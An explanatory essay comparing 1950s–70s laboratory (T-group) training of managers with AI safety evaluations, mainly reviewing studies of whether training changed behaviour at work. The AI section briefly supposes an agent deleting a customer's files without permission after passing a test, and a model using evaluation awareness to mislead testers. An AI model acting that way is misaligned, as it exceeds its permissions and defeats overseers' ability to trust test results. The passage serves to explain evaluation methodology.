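# Transfer from controlled settings: laboratory training in organisations and safety evaluation in AI

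## What were laboratory training and stranger groups, and what is an AI safety evaluation?

Transfer occurs when what a person or machine learned or showed in a controlled setting carries over to another setting. From the late 1940s, American companies sent managers away to laboratory training, residential courses at which people learned about group behaviour by studying their own group as it worked. Many participants came home enthusiastic, but follow-up studies of their behaviour at work gave mixed results. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) now face a similar question about their safety evaluations, which are tests, usually run before release, of whether a model behaves harmfully or against the wishes of its developer or users. Newer models often do better on these tests than older ones did, but researchers dispute how much of the improvement remains once people use the models.

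### From Connecticut to Bethel

Laboratory training began more or less by accident at a workshop on discrimination. In 1946 the Connecticut Interracial Commission wanted to teach community leaders how to promote fair employment and reduce racial and religious hostility. It asked for help from Kurt Lewin, a German-Jewish psychologist who had emigrated in 1933 and who directed the Research Center for Group Dynamics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

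According to Yalom's *Group Therapy and the Encounter Group* (1995), the workshop started conventionally, with groups of ten discussing problems that members had brought from home while researchers coded how people behaved. In the evenings the group leaders and researchers met to pool their observations. Some participants heard about these meetings and asked to come. The staff were reluctant because they feared exposing their own inadequacies and did not know how people would react to hearing their behaviour discussed openly, but they agreed to a trial. Participants soon began to add their own observations and, according to NTL's *Kurt Lewin's Legacy*, sometimes to contradict the staff's. Before long everyone was attending, and the sessions could run for three hours.

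The staff concluded that people learn most about groups by examining their own. This approach took the workplace out of the discussion. The daytime groups had worked on problems from home, but Yalom writes that the groups that grew out of the evening sessions came to discourage such talk and to value whatever was happening in the room.

Lewin died of a heart attack before the first summer session, on 11 February 1947 according to infed. Three colleagues carried on with money from the Office of Naval Research: the social psychologist Ronald Lippitt, the philosopher of education Kenneth Benne, and Leland Bradford, who ran adult education at the National Education Association. They chose Bethel, a village in Maine, because it was remote, and thought of it as a "cultural island" away from the usual distractions of personal and organisational life. Their organisation became the National Training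 Laboratories (NTL). In 1949 its staff shortened "basic skill training group" to "T-group", which became the lasting name for the small, largely unstructured discussion group at the centre of the course.

Industry took an interest in the 1950s. Robert Blake and Jane Mouton, psychologists at the University of Texas, helped run laboratories for managers at the Baton Rouge refinery of the oil company later named Exxon. Blake and Mouton (1979), in *Why the OD Movement Is "Stuck" and How to Break It Loose*, recall that the executives, out of respect for Harvard, insisted on giving half the time to business-school case studies. Participants found the cases so dull beside the T-groups that the organisers dropped them after four laboratories. The refinery also faced a serious strike threat, so management asked for exercises on conflict between groups. Two T-groups competed to make the better product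 and then examined how the rivalry had affected them. Trainers at Bethel had resisted this exercise as disruptive.

More followed at the company's Bayway refinery in New Jersey, where Blake worked on a three-year contract and the company held some two dozen seminars. Eastman School of Music's *Growth and Development* dates the first large-scale corporate use of T-group methods to Bayway in 1958, though that depends on whether the earlier sessions at Baton Rouge count.

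### Inside a residential laboratory

*Concepts of Personal Change in Modern Organization Theory*, Sharp's 1967 literature review, describes a typical laboratory. Between 50 and 75 managers from various companies lived at a conference centre and spent all their time on the course. The staff divided them into T-groups of ten to sixteen people, including one or two trainers, and each group met once or twice a day for two to three weeks. A consultant who began working with T-groups in 1960 recalls in *Papers on Organization Development* that sessions at Bethel then lasted three weeks, but that a week had become normal within a decade.

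The group's trainer set no agenda, appointed no chairman and declined to lead. Delbecq's *Sensitivity Training* (January 1970), whose title is another name for this kind of course, described how participants fell back on their usual habits. They hinted at their status, proposed formal procedures, looked for a leader or tried to become one. A manager who ran every meeting at work would probably try to run this one too, in front of a dozen people who had agreed to watch.

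Next came feedback, a word Lewin had borrowed from electrical engineering. In a T-group it meant telling another member how his behaviour had just struck you. The trainer went first, speaking about his own feelings openly and with as little judgement as possible. Some trainers taught explicit rules. Golembiewski and Blumberg, in *Sensitivity Training in "Cousin" Groups* (1969), asked participants to talk about events in the room, to address a single act instead of the whole person, and to report an effect on themselves without interpreting the other's motives. For practice they gave participants an example that broke the rules, in which the speaker swears at a man named Charlie and blames Charlie's faults on rejection by his father. An acceptable version might be: "When you cut me off a minute ago, I stopped wanting to contribute."

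If the group went well, these exchanges produced new norms. Golembiewski and Blumberg describe a loop in which one person admits to a feeling or an idea and a second becomes more open in reply. Both then see less risk in speaking, and trust rises, which makes the next admission easier. The loop runs in reverse when people hide what they think. Delbecq reports that groups usually went through a period of mutual distrust before trust began to build. After that, members could try out unfamiliar behaviour. For example, a man who usually chaired the group could sit back for a morning and see whether it managed without him.

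Lectures ran alongside, to give participants concepts for what they were experiencing. According to Sharp, the course usually covered individuals and small groups in the early days, roles and organisations in the middle, and change and its application at the end. In the last days, participants also discussed problems at home and what they might do about them. This seems to have been the least developed part of the course. Golembiewski and Blumberg deliberately spent their week on skills they thought would transfer easily, and left work on transfer itself to a later phase. Blake and Mouton report that managers at Baton Rouge got an exercise or two on applying what they had learned. Delbecq, who thought well of the method, asked for far more attention to transfer.

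### Unfreezing, moving, freezing

The trainers' theory of why laboratory training should change people came from Lewin. He held that behaviour (B) is a function of both the person or group (P) and the environment (E), which he wrote as B = f(P, E). At any moment some forces push behaviour one way and others push it the opposite way. Where they balance, behaviour stays roughly level, a condition Lewin called a quasi-stationary equilibrium. In his example of factory output, the wish for more money pushes production up, the strain of harder work pulls it down, and the rate hardly changes for months.

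A lasting change from a present level L1 to a new level L2 therefore has three parts. Unfreezing upsets the balance that holds behaviour at L1, either by adding forces in the desired direction or by weakening those that oppose it; Lewin generally preferred the latter. Moving takes behaviour to L2. Freezing builds a new balance of forces around L2, so that behaviour does not slide back. Lewin insisted on this last part, and wanted planners to make permanence part of the goal from the start. *The Origins of Lewin's Three Step Model of Change* (Burnes, 2019) quotes his remark that improvement in a group is often short-lived, and that after a "shot in the arm" the group soon returns to its old level.

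The psychologist Edgar Schein spread Lewin's model in its best-known wording, "unfreezing, changing and refreezing". In *Kurt Lewin's Change Theory*, Schein (2014) writes that he had studied prisoners of the Chinese Communists during the Korean War, found existing theories of attitude change too shallow to account for what had happened to them, and built on Lewin's instead.

Scholars dispute how much of the model is Lewin's. Researchers interviewed about their critical article in Social Science Space's *Taking Foundational Research Out of the Cold* (2015) argue that later writers inflated a small summary remark in one of his last papers into a grand theory. Burnes concedes that the three labels appear in only three late publications, but shows that Lewin had already made the same argument in 1943, including the demand for permanence, in the older vocabulary of his field theory.

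A T-group closely fits the first two steps of Lewin's scheme of unfreezing, moving and freezing. Taking away titles, agendas and procedure unfreezes existing behaviour, and practice among sympathetic people moves it. Freezing is the difficult step, because any new balance a manager reached at Bethel depended partly on the forces there. Lewin's formula treats behaviour as a function of the person and the environment, and the environment changes when the manager goes home.

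### Why strangers, and what they went home to

The members of a stranger group had no shared history and no ranks that mattered. Nobody could promote anybody else, and members could criticise each other without having to work together afterwards. Sharp lists psychological safety among the conditions for learning in a laboratory, and part of that safety came from mistakes having no consequences there.

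The consultant in *Papers on Organization Development* helped to train the staff who ran T-groups inside Esso Research & Engineering, and came to think the groups unsafe in business organisations. Their warmth led colleagues to reveal things that were later used against them in performance evaluations or office politics. George Odiorne, a professor of industrial relations and a fierce critic of the method, tells a similar story in *The Trouble With Sensitivity Training* (1963). A consulting firm takes the research executives of a midwestern engineering company to a lodge in Wisconsin, where a leader with no training in the method gets them to voice their hostilities. After they return to the laboratory, many senior scientists resign. Odiorne does not name the company and plainly enjoys telling the story, which makes it somewhat less reliable, but it agrees with what the consultant, who was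 friendlier to the method, saw at Esso.

In the 1950s or early 1960s, a participant returned from the laboratory to a company with different rules. Rank decided who spoke and whose view prevailed, and superiors set the task and divided it into parts. The T-group had tried to do without rank and had to find its own task. Firms also had strong norms against showing feeling at work and tolerated a much narrower range of emotion than they do today. Keeping a reaction to oneself, which the laboratory treated as a failing, counted as good manners or prudence at the office. Delbecq summarises the views of the movement's favourite writers, who opposed the conventional firm and argued that it blocked communication, stifled innovation and kept up a facade of conformity. But the scientists Odiorne describes had produced patents at a great rate for years in what he calls "good-mannered pomposity", and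 their politeness may have been useful.

So the features that made the laboratory a good place to learn also made it unlike the place where the learning had to be of use. Trainers knew this and tried moving the groups closer to the job, which gave rise to a standard vocabulary:

- A **stranger group** brings together people from different organisations.
- A **cousin group** consists of people from one organisation who do not usually work together.
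- A **family group** is an actual work team, often a manager and the people who report to him.

Most T-groups were stranger groups, according to a 1969 article cited in Batista's *A Brief History of T-Groups*. Golembiewski and Blumberg describe the usual plan as a progression from strangers to cousins to family, but add that some experienced trainers argued for starting inside the organisation. In their own cousin laboratories, two T-groups of ten, all from one company, met for a week. Each participant also had a partner in the other group, and late in the week the partners compared in writing how they saw themselves and each other. The design emphasised trust because cousins, unlike strangers, would meet again and had loyalties to protect.

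Sharp reports that problems in transferring learning are less evident when training and work are closer together. But candour also becomes more dangerous. NTL admits in its own history that attempts to run T-groups in-house mostly failed, because participants brought their ties, authority and rivalries with them.

Organisation development (OD) went further, using behavioural science in planned efforts to improve how a whole organisation works. Blake and Mouton held that a company could train every one of its managers as individuals and still have done no OD, because individuals in isolation can do little about rules, precedents and past practice. In their own six-phase programme, managers first learned theory and took part in T-group sessions. Actual work teams then trained together, followed by departments that had to cooperate. In the remaining phases, management set goals for the whole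 organisation, carried them out with a consultant's help and worked to stabilise the result. That final phase is Lewin's freezing, and it takes place at work. Delbecq also warned against confusing OD with sending a few people to a stranger laboratory, though he thought such laboratories were useful preparation for it.

### How an AI model gets from training to use

Most of the AI models discussed here are language models. A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a procedure that uses them to predict what comes next in a text. Developers begin with pretraining, in which a program runs the model over an enormous quantity of text and repeatedly adjusts the weights to make the correct continuation slightly more likely. The resulting model can continue almost any document, including harmful ones.

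Further training makes the model usable. The model first learns to imitate sample answers. It then makes many attempts at a task, a grader scores them, and the training program adjusts the weights so that attempts like the high-scoring ones become more likely. The grader may be a person, another model or an automatic check, such as whether a piece of code runs. Safety training uses the same techniques to teach a model, for example, to refuse to help with a crime or to report honestly that it failed at a task. Developers reward behaviour in the situations included in training rather than installing a rule for the model to look up, so what the model does elsewhere depends on what it learned from those situations.

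In a safety evaluation, testers put a model in situations they have chosen, record what it does and score the record. In a simple evaluation, they send a thousand requests for help with something harmful and count how often the model complies. Other evaluations test agents, which are AI models that use tools to act over many steps, for example to edit files or send messages. For these, the testers may build a mock company with a mailbox, a set of documents and some opportunity to cheat. An evaluation gain is a better safety-test result than that of an earlier model, or of the same model before further training. For example, a developer has an evaluation gain if the old model misbehaved in 40 runs out of a thousand and the new one does so in 10.

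Deployment is the use of a model by real users or inside a company, rather than in a test. In deployment, testers do not choose the situations. Users write ambiguously, keep a conversation going for hours, connect the model to systems its developer has never seen, and sometimes try to make it misbehave.

The T-group laboratory corresponds more closely to safety training than to safety evaluation, because training is where the learning happens, although the laboratory and the evaluation are both artificial and both come before the real setting. An evaluation corresponds to the questionnaires that Golembiewski and Blumberg gave their participants before and after the week, and what it measures may or may not be what matters.

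### Two different failures

Transfer consists of generalisation, which means that the behaviour appears in the new setting, and maintenance, which means that it lasts there. A manager who listens to subordinates in his first week back from training but has stopped by the spring has generalised the behaviour without maintaining it. An AI model's weights usually stay fixed while people use it, so its training does not fade as a manager's might, but its behaviour can still drift as a conversation lengthens or as its tools and instructions change.

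Behaviour outside the training setting may disappoint because transfer failed, meaning that a real change did not carry over. Suppose a manager learns at Bethel to stop interrupting, and his T-group and trainer correctly observe the change. Back at work, his own superior interrupts people in meetings, and within a month the manager is doing it again.

Alternatively, the test failed to predict later behaviour. Suppose a developer asks a model, in a multiple-choice question, whether it would delete a customer's files without permission, and it answers "no" every time. But as an agent with real access to the files, it deletes them to free up space. The test recorded only what the model would say about deleting files, so the model need not have lost any good behaviour after the test. A model might also mislead testers if it can tell a test from real use, an ability researchers call evaluation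 awareness. Laboratory training had a similar problem. Odiorne complained that one of the best available studies had tested participants on how well they perceived the personal relations in a popular film. A manager could do well on that test and still treat his staff exactly as before.

Either failure can occur without the other. Suppose that after further training, a model's rate of harmful behaviour falls from 10% to 2% in a test and from 20% to 12% in deployment. The full improvement of eight percentage points has carried over, but the rate in deployment is still six times the rate in the test. Now suppose that the test rate again falls from 10% to 2%, but the deployment rate stays at 2% throughout. The final test score predicts the deployment rate exactly, although none of the improvement has carried over.

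Researchers can tell which failure has occurred only if they measure behaviour in both settings, before and after the training, and few studies of managers or models have all four measurements. The two failures also need different remedies. If the behaviour did not carry over, either the training or the setting the manager or model goes to has to change. If the test did not predict behaviour in the other setting, a better test will reveal the problem, while more training aimed at the old test may only raise the score.

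## Did people behave differently at work after laboratory training?

Odiorne's 1963 attack on laboratory training began as one side of a public debate. His central charge was that nobody had shown that the training changed what people did at work. He found no conclusive study in the periodicals from 1948 to 1961, and no proof in 51 books, 68 articles and 7 pamphlets from other publishers. His opponent in the debate was Chris Argyris, a Yale professor who ran laboratories for companies and had produced one of the two studies Odiorne rated highest. Argyris's participants were better at describing colleagues in interpersonal terms after the course, but only colleagues who had also attended. Odiorne wondered whether two weeks together in a submarine would have had the same effect.

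The psychologists John Campbell and Marvin Dunnette, who reviewed the research in 1968, distinguished between internal and external criteria. An internal criterion is a measure tied to the content of the training but not directly to the job. Examples are attitude questionnaires and the film test, which Odiorne thought gave no evidence about behaviour on the job. An external criterion concerns behaviour or results at work, such as what a manager's subordinates say about him six months after the training. Internal criteria are much easier to collect, and they suit a course whose aims are personal. *An Evaluation of a Longterm Management Training Program* (1971), for example, used change in attitudes and values as its internal criterion because the programme stressed personal growth.

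External criteria raised another difficulty, which Odiorne also saw. Measuring a change in behaviour requires knowing which behaviour to look for, and trainers seldom specified one. They spoke of "authenticity in interpersonal relations" or of unfreezing managers' minds, so researchers each chose their own measures. *An Evaluation of a Human Development Laboratory* (Krumm, 1977) cites a review that had counted more than 300 different outcome measures by 1974.

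### Asking the people back home

Argyris (1963), in *A Comment On George Odiorne's Paper*, replied that evidence from the workplace did exist. Four researchers had asked people other than the trainees to report changes in behaviour, three of them using control groups, and had published both favourable and unfavourable results. This reply is a little unfair to Odiorne, because he had searched published work and Argyris could cite only one of the four studies to a journal. Two were papers from an oil company and a Canadian electricity utility. Argyris was right, however, that Odiorne rejected anecdotes as a defence of the training but rested most of his attack on them, numbering eleven.

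Argyris also mentioned a much larger study, finished but not yet in print, by Douglas Bunker, who had directed research at NTL. Bunker published it in 1965 as *Individual Applications of Laboratory Training*. He followed 229 people who had attended NTL laboratories and 112 comparable people who had not. About a year after the training, he asked people in both groups, and several of their co-workers, whether those people had changed how they worked with others. The co-workers reported change more often in the trained group, mainly greater openness and more skill in dealing with people. Few studies of the period had a sample this large or waited this long. The result is evidence of maintenance as well as generalisation.

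In a 1967 paper, Bunker and Eric Knowles used co-workers' reports to compare two-week and three-week laboratories. Co-workers reported more change after the longer laboratories. Those in both groups knew that the person had been away on a course, so that knowledge alone cannot easily explain the difference. The comparison is weaker evidence that length itself made the difference, since a three-week laboratory may also have a different programme and attract different people.

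Matthew Miles studied 34 elementary-school principals who had spent two weeks in a human relations laboratory. Banmen and Capelle, summarising his 1965 report, write that Miles asked the principals' friends and colleagues about them eight months later and found positive changes. According to Krumm, Miles formed a comparison group by asking each participant to name someone of the same age and sex in a similar job who had decided not to attend. Krafft, in a thesis on schoolteachers, interviewed participants, fellow teachers and school principals six months after a laboratory. All three groups reported a highly significant change in how the participants behaved at school, including more willingness to share information. The principals' agreement adds some support, since a principal has less reason than a friend to judge generously.

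### Fourteen insurance agents

Krumm took a different approach and got much less encouraging results. He compared 14 successful life insurance agents who had paid to attend a three-and-a-half-day laboratory in Louisiana with 13 similar agents who went to a sales seminar at the same school three weeks later. All the agents rated themselves on seven-point scales for qualities such as openness and tolerance of conflict before their course, immediately after it and eight weeks later. Each agent also named three people from his daily life, one from home and two from work, who rated him on the same scales before the course and eight weeks after it.

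On the last day, every laboratory participant scored the experience at 6 or 7 out of 7 and expected the change to carry over. Their self-ratings had risen sharply on 11 of the 24 scales, while those of the sales group had hardly changed. Eight weeks later, most of the gain had disappeared. The laboratory group's self-ratings were a little higher than at the start and roughly level with those of the sales group, which had rated itself higher to begin with. Most participants still thought well of the laboratory, but half of those who replied now thought it less likely to make a difference at home.

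The people back home saw no difference between the two groups. Krumm's possible explanations include that the agents changed only internally, that the scales missed the changes, and that the agents did not change. With so few agents, a modest effect could also have gone undetected. No one back home rated the agents in the first week or two after the course, so the ratings cannot show whether the agents never behaved differently at work or did so at first and then stopped.

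Krumm's raters may have seen no change, while the co-workers Bunker questioned did, partly because Krumm's training lasted only three and a half days, compared with two or three weeks for a typical laboratory. But the two researchers also measured change differently. Bunker asked co-workers whether someone had changed, so they had to remember what the person had been like a year before, and the wording could encourage them to look for change. Krumm had raters score the agent as he was at the time, on two occasions, and then calculated the difference. This method gives raters less encouragement to find change, but it can miss improvements that the form doesn't cover. Open questions are better suited to a course whose effects differ from person to person, but they also make it easier for co-workers to report change out of politeness.

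### Friendly raters, willing subjects

In most of these studies, the participants helped choose who would judge them. A manager who returned enthusiastic about the training would probably not choose a subordinate who strongly disliked him. Force had 35 participants rated by an intimate and a job colleague of their own choosing, and recommended that later researchers try observers whom the participants had not picked.

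Raters' kindness matters less if trained and untrained people both choose their own raters, because it should then raise both sets of scores by about the same amount. But the comparison doesn't remove the effect of raters knowing who was trained. A colleague who knows that a man has spent two weeks learning to listen may start to notice him listening, or may credit the course with something he would have done anyway. This could account for some of Bunker's result, though it's hard to say how much. The same effect makes Krumm's result look worse for the training, because his raters were also friends and associates chosen by the agents, and they still reported no change.

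The participants had also usually chosen to attend. Krumm cites some studies in which volunteers for laboratories had a lower sense of well-being, more stress and more psychological symptoms than non-volunteers, and others that found no such difference. Someone who signs up at a low point may well improve without help. Miles's comparison group does not solve this problem. Its members resembled the principals in age, sex and job, but they had decided against going and may have been less interested in changing. One researcher instead compared participants with volunteers who had agreed to wait for their training. This matches the two groups for motivation, but people who know they are waiting may put off changing until their turn comes.

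Dropout may have biased Krumm's comparison group, which came from the sales seminar. He approached 30 agents, but only 13 completed all the forms. Five of those who dropped out had returned their first questionnaire, and they rated themselves lower than those who stayed. The sales group may therefore have looked more accomplished than it was, which would help explain why the laboratory group seemed to start behind it.

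In a 1974 experiment that Krumm describes, McCardel and Murray tested whether the group work itself had any effect. They compared a weekend encounter group, which is similar to a T-group, with two control groups. One stayed at home. The other came to the same site and spent the weekend on recreation, but was told that it was also an encounter group. On self-report questionnaires, the encounter group improved more than the group at home but no more than the recreation group. McCardel and Murray concluded that expecting to change accounted for the reported improvement.

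Their finding is a serious problem for studies that rely on participants' self-reports at the end of a course. It is less of a problem for co-workers' reports months later, because enthusiasm from a pleasant weekend should have worn off by then. A later meta-analysis, *Group Sensitivity Training*, also found larger effects on behavioural measures than on self-reports, whereas enthusiasm alone should have produced larger effects on self-reports.

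### What the reviewers made of it

Reviewers who read largely the same studies came to different conclusions. Champion (1973), in *Behavioral Science Technology and Organizational Effectiveness*, compares three of these reviewers, including Dorothy Stock and Robert House. Stock, who favoured the method, conceded that the research had many flaws but listed about a dozen things that T-groups had been shown to influence, from self-insight to skill in diagnosing organisational problems. In 1967, House called the T-group a potentially powerful tool whose effects varied with the person and the situation. He was troubled by the anxiety it was designed to cause, and wanted companies to use it sparingly until there was better evidence.

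Dunnette and Campbell's 1968 review was the most critical. They found little firm evidence that the training changed attitudes, outlook or perception of others, which covers most of the internal criteria. On external criteria, they accepted that colleagues reported change more often in trained people than in similar untrained people. But they thought such reports were open to too many kinds of bias to be trusted, and they saw little sign that any large proportion of trainees had changed substantially at work. They wrote that whatever change did occur "may not contribute in any way to changes in overall job effectiveness".

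Argyris answered that these effects were very hard to measure and that conventional research methods were poorly suited to them. His objection was reasonable up to a point. Trainers can't easily run a T-group without its members knowing they are in one, and a questionnaire built to measure stable traits will probably miss the effects of two weeks of training. But difficulty in measuring an effect is not evidence that it exists, and Argyris himself had relied on controlled studies to answer Odiorne in 1963.

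Peter Smith's 1975 review, which Krumm summarises, covered 100 studies, each with at least twenty hours of training, a control group and repeated measurements. In 78 of them, participants changed significantly more than controls. Only 31 of the 100 studies included a follow-up, and the change persisted in 21 of those. Smith also found that change faded more often in groups of strangers than among people who worked together. Krumm cautions that most studies relied on participants' accounts of themselves. The 78 favourable results are therefore better evidence of how people felt after the training than of what they did at work.

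### Was the change an improvement?

Odiorne had asked whether making people more authentic, if the training did so, was good for them and for the company. Even a perfect study of behaviour would not answer that. In one of his anecdotes, a large firm's laboratory became known as the place where problem managers went "to get straightened up". Managers who had attended left the firm at four times the rate of its management as a whole, and one able man resigned when he was told to attend. Yet the superiors of some others said that they were back on track and doing excellent work. Odiorne uses the anecdote to criticise laboratories, but it shows little, since a firm that sends its problem managers on a course should expect to lose more of them than usual. Still, a study that measured only whether people had changed would have counted both the departures and the improvements as change.

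Mann (1970), in *Sensitivity Training: Should We Use It?*, explains why the results might vary so much. Mann, a Captain in the US Air Force, had read both sides of the debate and thought that Argyris had answered some of Odiorne's points, but he still held one objection. People learn a particular behaviour when they are rewarded for it at each step, and in a T-group the rewards come from a dozen members with different values, who may encourage the wrong behaviour as readily as the right one. Mann compared the outcome to genetic mutation. Some desirable change may occur fairly regularly across many trainees, but a manager who wants a specific change in a specific person has little reason to expect it. This agrees with House's view that the effects differ from person to person. It also makes averages hard to interpret, because a group in which some people improve and others get worse may show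 no change overall.

The training carried some risk of harm. Argyris had put the number of psychotic episodes at about four in 10,000 trainees, which he said was below the national rate, and all of those affected had a psychiatric history. Mann was not much reassured, because these histories meant that laboratories had admitted people they should have screened out. He advised companies to let employees refuse the training without penalty.

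Mann concluded that the training did change how people behaved towards each other, and that there was even some evidence that they were better off for it. He looked specifically for evidence that their organisations had benefited and found none. He thought this was significant because such evidence would have been the best defence of the method, and its supporters were not using it. Three years later, Champion also accepted that some change had reached the workplace, but added that it had often done harm as well as good.

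The two debaters agreed more about how to train managers inside a company than their papers suggest. Answering questions from the audience, Odiorne said that managers trained among strangers seldom carried anything back to the job, but that a working team trained together under a responsible trainer could make better decisions and change faster. Argyris said that he would begin in a company only after finding out whether it could handle a laboratory, and that he would start with the people at the top. The best follow-up studies make it likely that some individual managers behaved differently after their training, at least in the eyes of colleagues. But a colleague's report that a manager has become more open describes only that manager. Researchers would have had to study the manager's department to learn whether it made better decisions or whether anyone else in it had changed.

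## Why did changes in individuals not change their organisations?

A manager could return from a course more open and still run his department as he had before. People explained this in different ways, and their explanations make different predictions. If the workplace punished the new behaviour, the same course should have worked better under some bosses than under others. If the problem was that the manager returned alone, training his colleagues with him should have solved it. If the content was too remote from the job, courses about real work problems should have worked better than courses about feelings. And if individuals were the wrong thing to change, even a good course for individuals, followed by a return to a friendly boss, would not have changed an organisation.

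### Working for the same boss

The best-known evidence about bosses comes from a study of foremen at International Harvester, a maker of trucks and farm machinery, which the psychologist Edwin Fleishman published in 1953. T-groups had not yet reached most companies, and the foremen took a more conventional course in human relations. Fleishman looked at two sides of leadership. Consideration is warmth, respect and a willingness to listen. Initiating structure is how much a leader organises and assigns the work and presses for results.

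Malacrea (1986), in *Some Organizational Variables Which Affect the Transfer of Human Relations Training*, describes a questionnaire with 48 items on how a foreman behaved towards his workers. Another 48 items covered how the foreman's own superior behaved towards him, and 40 more covered what that superior expected. The superior's behaviour and expectations made up the foreman's "leadership climate". Foremen treated their workers much as their superiors treated them, whether or not they had taken the course.

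This is what we would expect from Lewin's formula. But a match between foremen and their superiors does not prove that the superiors undid the training. A superior may promote foremen who resemble him, and tight deadlines can make everyone in a shop brusque.

*A longitudinal study of the effects of a human relations training program* (Hand and Slocum, 1972) used a stronger design, measuring the same managers before the training and 18 months after it. It compared 21 managers who took a human relations course with 21 who did not. The trained managers came to think better of the human relations side of their jobs, and their performance improved. The untrained managers changed by almost the same amount in the opposite direction.

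*Organizational Climate and the Effectiveness of a Human Relations Training Program* (Hand, Richards and Slocum, 1973) seems to concern the same course, and adds an earlier measurement and a question about climate. Attitudes and behaviour had hardly changed 90 days after the training. The gains appeared only at 18 months, and they depended on how a manager perceived the organisation's climate.

The delay fits poorly with the simplest version of the punishment explanation, in which managers return from training changed and conditions at work gradually undo the change, because these managers returned much the same and changed later. Perhaps a favourable climate rewarded small attempts until they became habits. The decline among the untrained managers suggests that something at work was making relations worse for everybody, and that training helped partly by protecting managers against it. The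 evidence on climate is weaker than it sounds. Dividing the 21 trained managers by how they saw their organisation leaves about ten in each group. The managers also judged the climate themselves, and a manager who has started getting on better with people may well find the organisation friendlier.

Malacrea tried to avoid this problem by inventing the climate. In his experiment, 45 students took two and a half hours of training in participative management, with videos and role plays, and another 60 took none. One and two weeks later, both groups worked through an "in-basket", a pile of memos to deal with as if they managed a supermarket or a clothing department. Malacrea randomly assigned the students to a fictional company that consulted its staff, an autocratic one or one with no described climate. He expected trained students in the autocratic company to drop what they had learned. The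 results leaned that way, but the differences were small enough to be due to chance. Students' attitudes to human relations skills and the passage of time both made a significant difference.

With only 15 trained students in each climate, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect. The autocratic boss was also just some background text and three memos, with no power to delay anyone's promotion. The null result is therefore only weak evidence against the idea that real bosses matter. But without support from the experiment, that idea rests on field studies, which did not control who worked for whom.

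### Twenty-three organisations

The largest comparison came from a five-year programme that the University of Michigan's Institute for Social Research began in 1966. Companies allowed repeated surveys of their staff and got help with organisation development in return. In *Development Techniques and Organizational Change*, Bowers (1971) reported results for 17,495 people in 23 organisations, mostly plants or marketing regions, belonging to ten companies. The companies' industries included paper, cars, chemicals and insurance.

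Everyone answered the same standard questionnaire, usually twice, about a year apart. It covered organisational climate, meaning the communication, decision-making, coordination, control and motivation that a work group experienced. It also covered leadership by managers, leadership among colleagues, and satisfaction with things like pay and the company. Between the two surveys, the organisations went through different programmes.

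Five organisations had only survey feedback, which was carried out at every level that took part. Staff tabulated the questionnaire answers for each work group and returned the results to that group's supervisor. An adviser went over the figures with him in private. The supervisor then met his subordinates, usually with the adviser present, to discuss what the figures meant and agree on what to do.

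Another five had laboratory training. Four had what Bowers called interpersonal process consultation, in which an adviser sat with groups, mostly at their ordinary work, and helped them talk about the feelings and conflicts that got in the way. Five had task process consultation, in which the adviser concentrated on a group's objectives and what was blocking them. In two organisations, supervisors received their figures in an envelope and nothing else happened. In the last two, a senior manager filed the figures in a cabinet, and Bowers counted these organisations as untreated.

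Bowers subtracted each earlier score from the later one and counted the increases and decreases. Across whole organisations, survey feedback was associated with better climate and better leadership by both managers and colleagues. Interpersonal process consultation was associated only with better leadership, and task process consultation with no reliable change. After laboratory training, climate and satisfaction got worse.

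The figures below come from a closer look at six sites and leave out the one with a task-centred programme. The same adviser ran the survey feedback and the laboratory training and looked after the untreated sites, so the contrast cannot be due to one programme having a better adviser. The leadership scores are changes on a five-point scale.

| | Survey feedback | Laboratory training | No treatment |
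|---|---|---|---|
| Groups whose climate improved | 58% | 38% | 30% |
| Groups whose climate worsened | 42% | 62% | 70% |
| Managers' leadership, where climate improved | +0.45 | +0.22 | +0.16 |
| Managers' leadership, where climate worsened | −0.04 | −0.22 | −0.16 |
| Colleagues' leadership, where climate improved | +0.31 | +0.22 | +0.15 |
| Colleagues' leadership, where climate worsened | −0.10 | −0.07 | −0.11 |

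In every column, leadership improved where climate improved and worsened where climate worsened. The difference between laboratory and untreated sites was very small by comparison. Weighting the managers' scores by the share of groups in each condition gives rough averages of +0.24 for survey feedback, −0.05 for laboratory training and −0.06 for no treatment.

Bowers's summary accurately associates laboratory training with "significant deterioration", but the phrase is easy to misread as meaning that the training caused harm. Climate, satisfaction and colleagues' leadership also fell in the organisations that received no intervention. Where researchers surveyed a third time, results for both groups in the following year were still neutral to negative. The figures are therefore fairly good evidence that the training did not help these organisations, but poor evidence that it damaged them.

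### Bringing the whole team

This laboratory training should have done well if the trouble with stranger groups was that each manager returned to colleagues who had not attended. Bowers writes that it used family groups almost exclusively. A boss and his subordinates spent between three days and two weeks at a motel or resort, where they alternated unstructured discussion with exercises such as building a tower. The trainers had years of experience and a good reputation. Each manager then returned to the office with the people he worked with most closely, and they had all heard the same things.

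So training people among strangers cannot be the whole explanation, but a similar problem could explain why the whole organisation did not improve. The training went mainly to groups at the top of each organisation, which Bowers calls capstone groups, and the levels below got little more than half-hearted survey feedback. A trained top team among hundreds of untrained people is in some ways in the same position as a trained manager with an untrained team.

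In *Development Techniques and Organizational Climate*, Bowers (1971) followed 888 work groups in 15 organisations and looked separately at those at the top. After laboratory training, members of the top groups reported less participation in decisions, less influence overall and less support from one another. Their managers put more stress on goals and gave more practical help with the work. Bowers saw a striking parallel with International Harvester, where human relations training had also mainly made supervisors more task-minded. He wondered whether managers came away from training with a stronger sense of their own importance. However, few top groups had received laboratory training, and support among colleagues also fell in the mixed set of other top groups he used for comparison.

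Candour is also riskier in a team than among strangers. Golembiewski and Blumberg, whose cousin groups faced a milder form of this problem, rejected other trainers' habit of keeping everything inside the T-group. They wanted participants to be open about divided loyalties, because they thought people who could not manage relations between two training groups were unlikely to manage them between two departments. They ran their design three times, and each time participants' answers to a questionnaire on how they diagnosed problems shifted in the intended direction. But participants filled in the second questionnaire at the closing session, so the shifts are not evidence of what happened at work.

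None of these researchers sent comparable managers to stranger, cousin and family groups and then followed all of them. The closest evidence is Peter Smith's review, which found that change faded more often among people trained with strangers. This is compatible with Bowers's results. Training with colleagues may help a person keep up a new behaviour, but a week at a motel does not change the team's meetings, budgets or superiors.

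### How far to trust the Michigan figures

William Torbert questioned the study in print in 1973, and William Pasmore offered a different explanation of its results in 1976. Bowers's own reports show several weaknesses. Organisations were not randomly assigned to programmes. Each organisation's programme depended on which adviser was free when it signed up, and advisers used the methods they were used to. Bowers checked whether advisers had chosen a method after seeing how a site was getting on, and found that in 14 of the 15 organisations in the second report the plan was in place before much survey data had gone back. That makes it less likely that laboratory training went to the organisations with the least chance of improving, but the organisations may still have differed in other ways.

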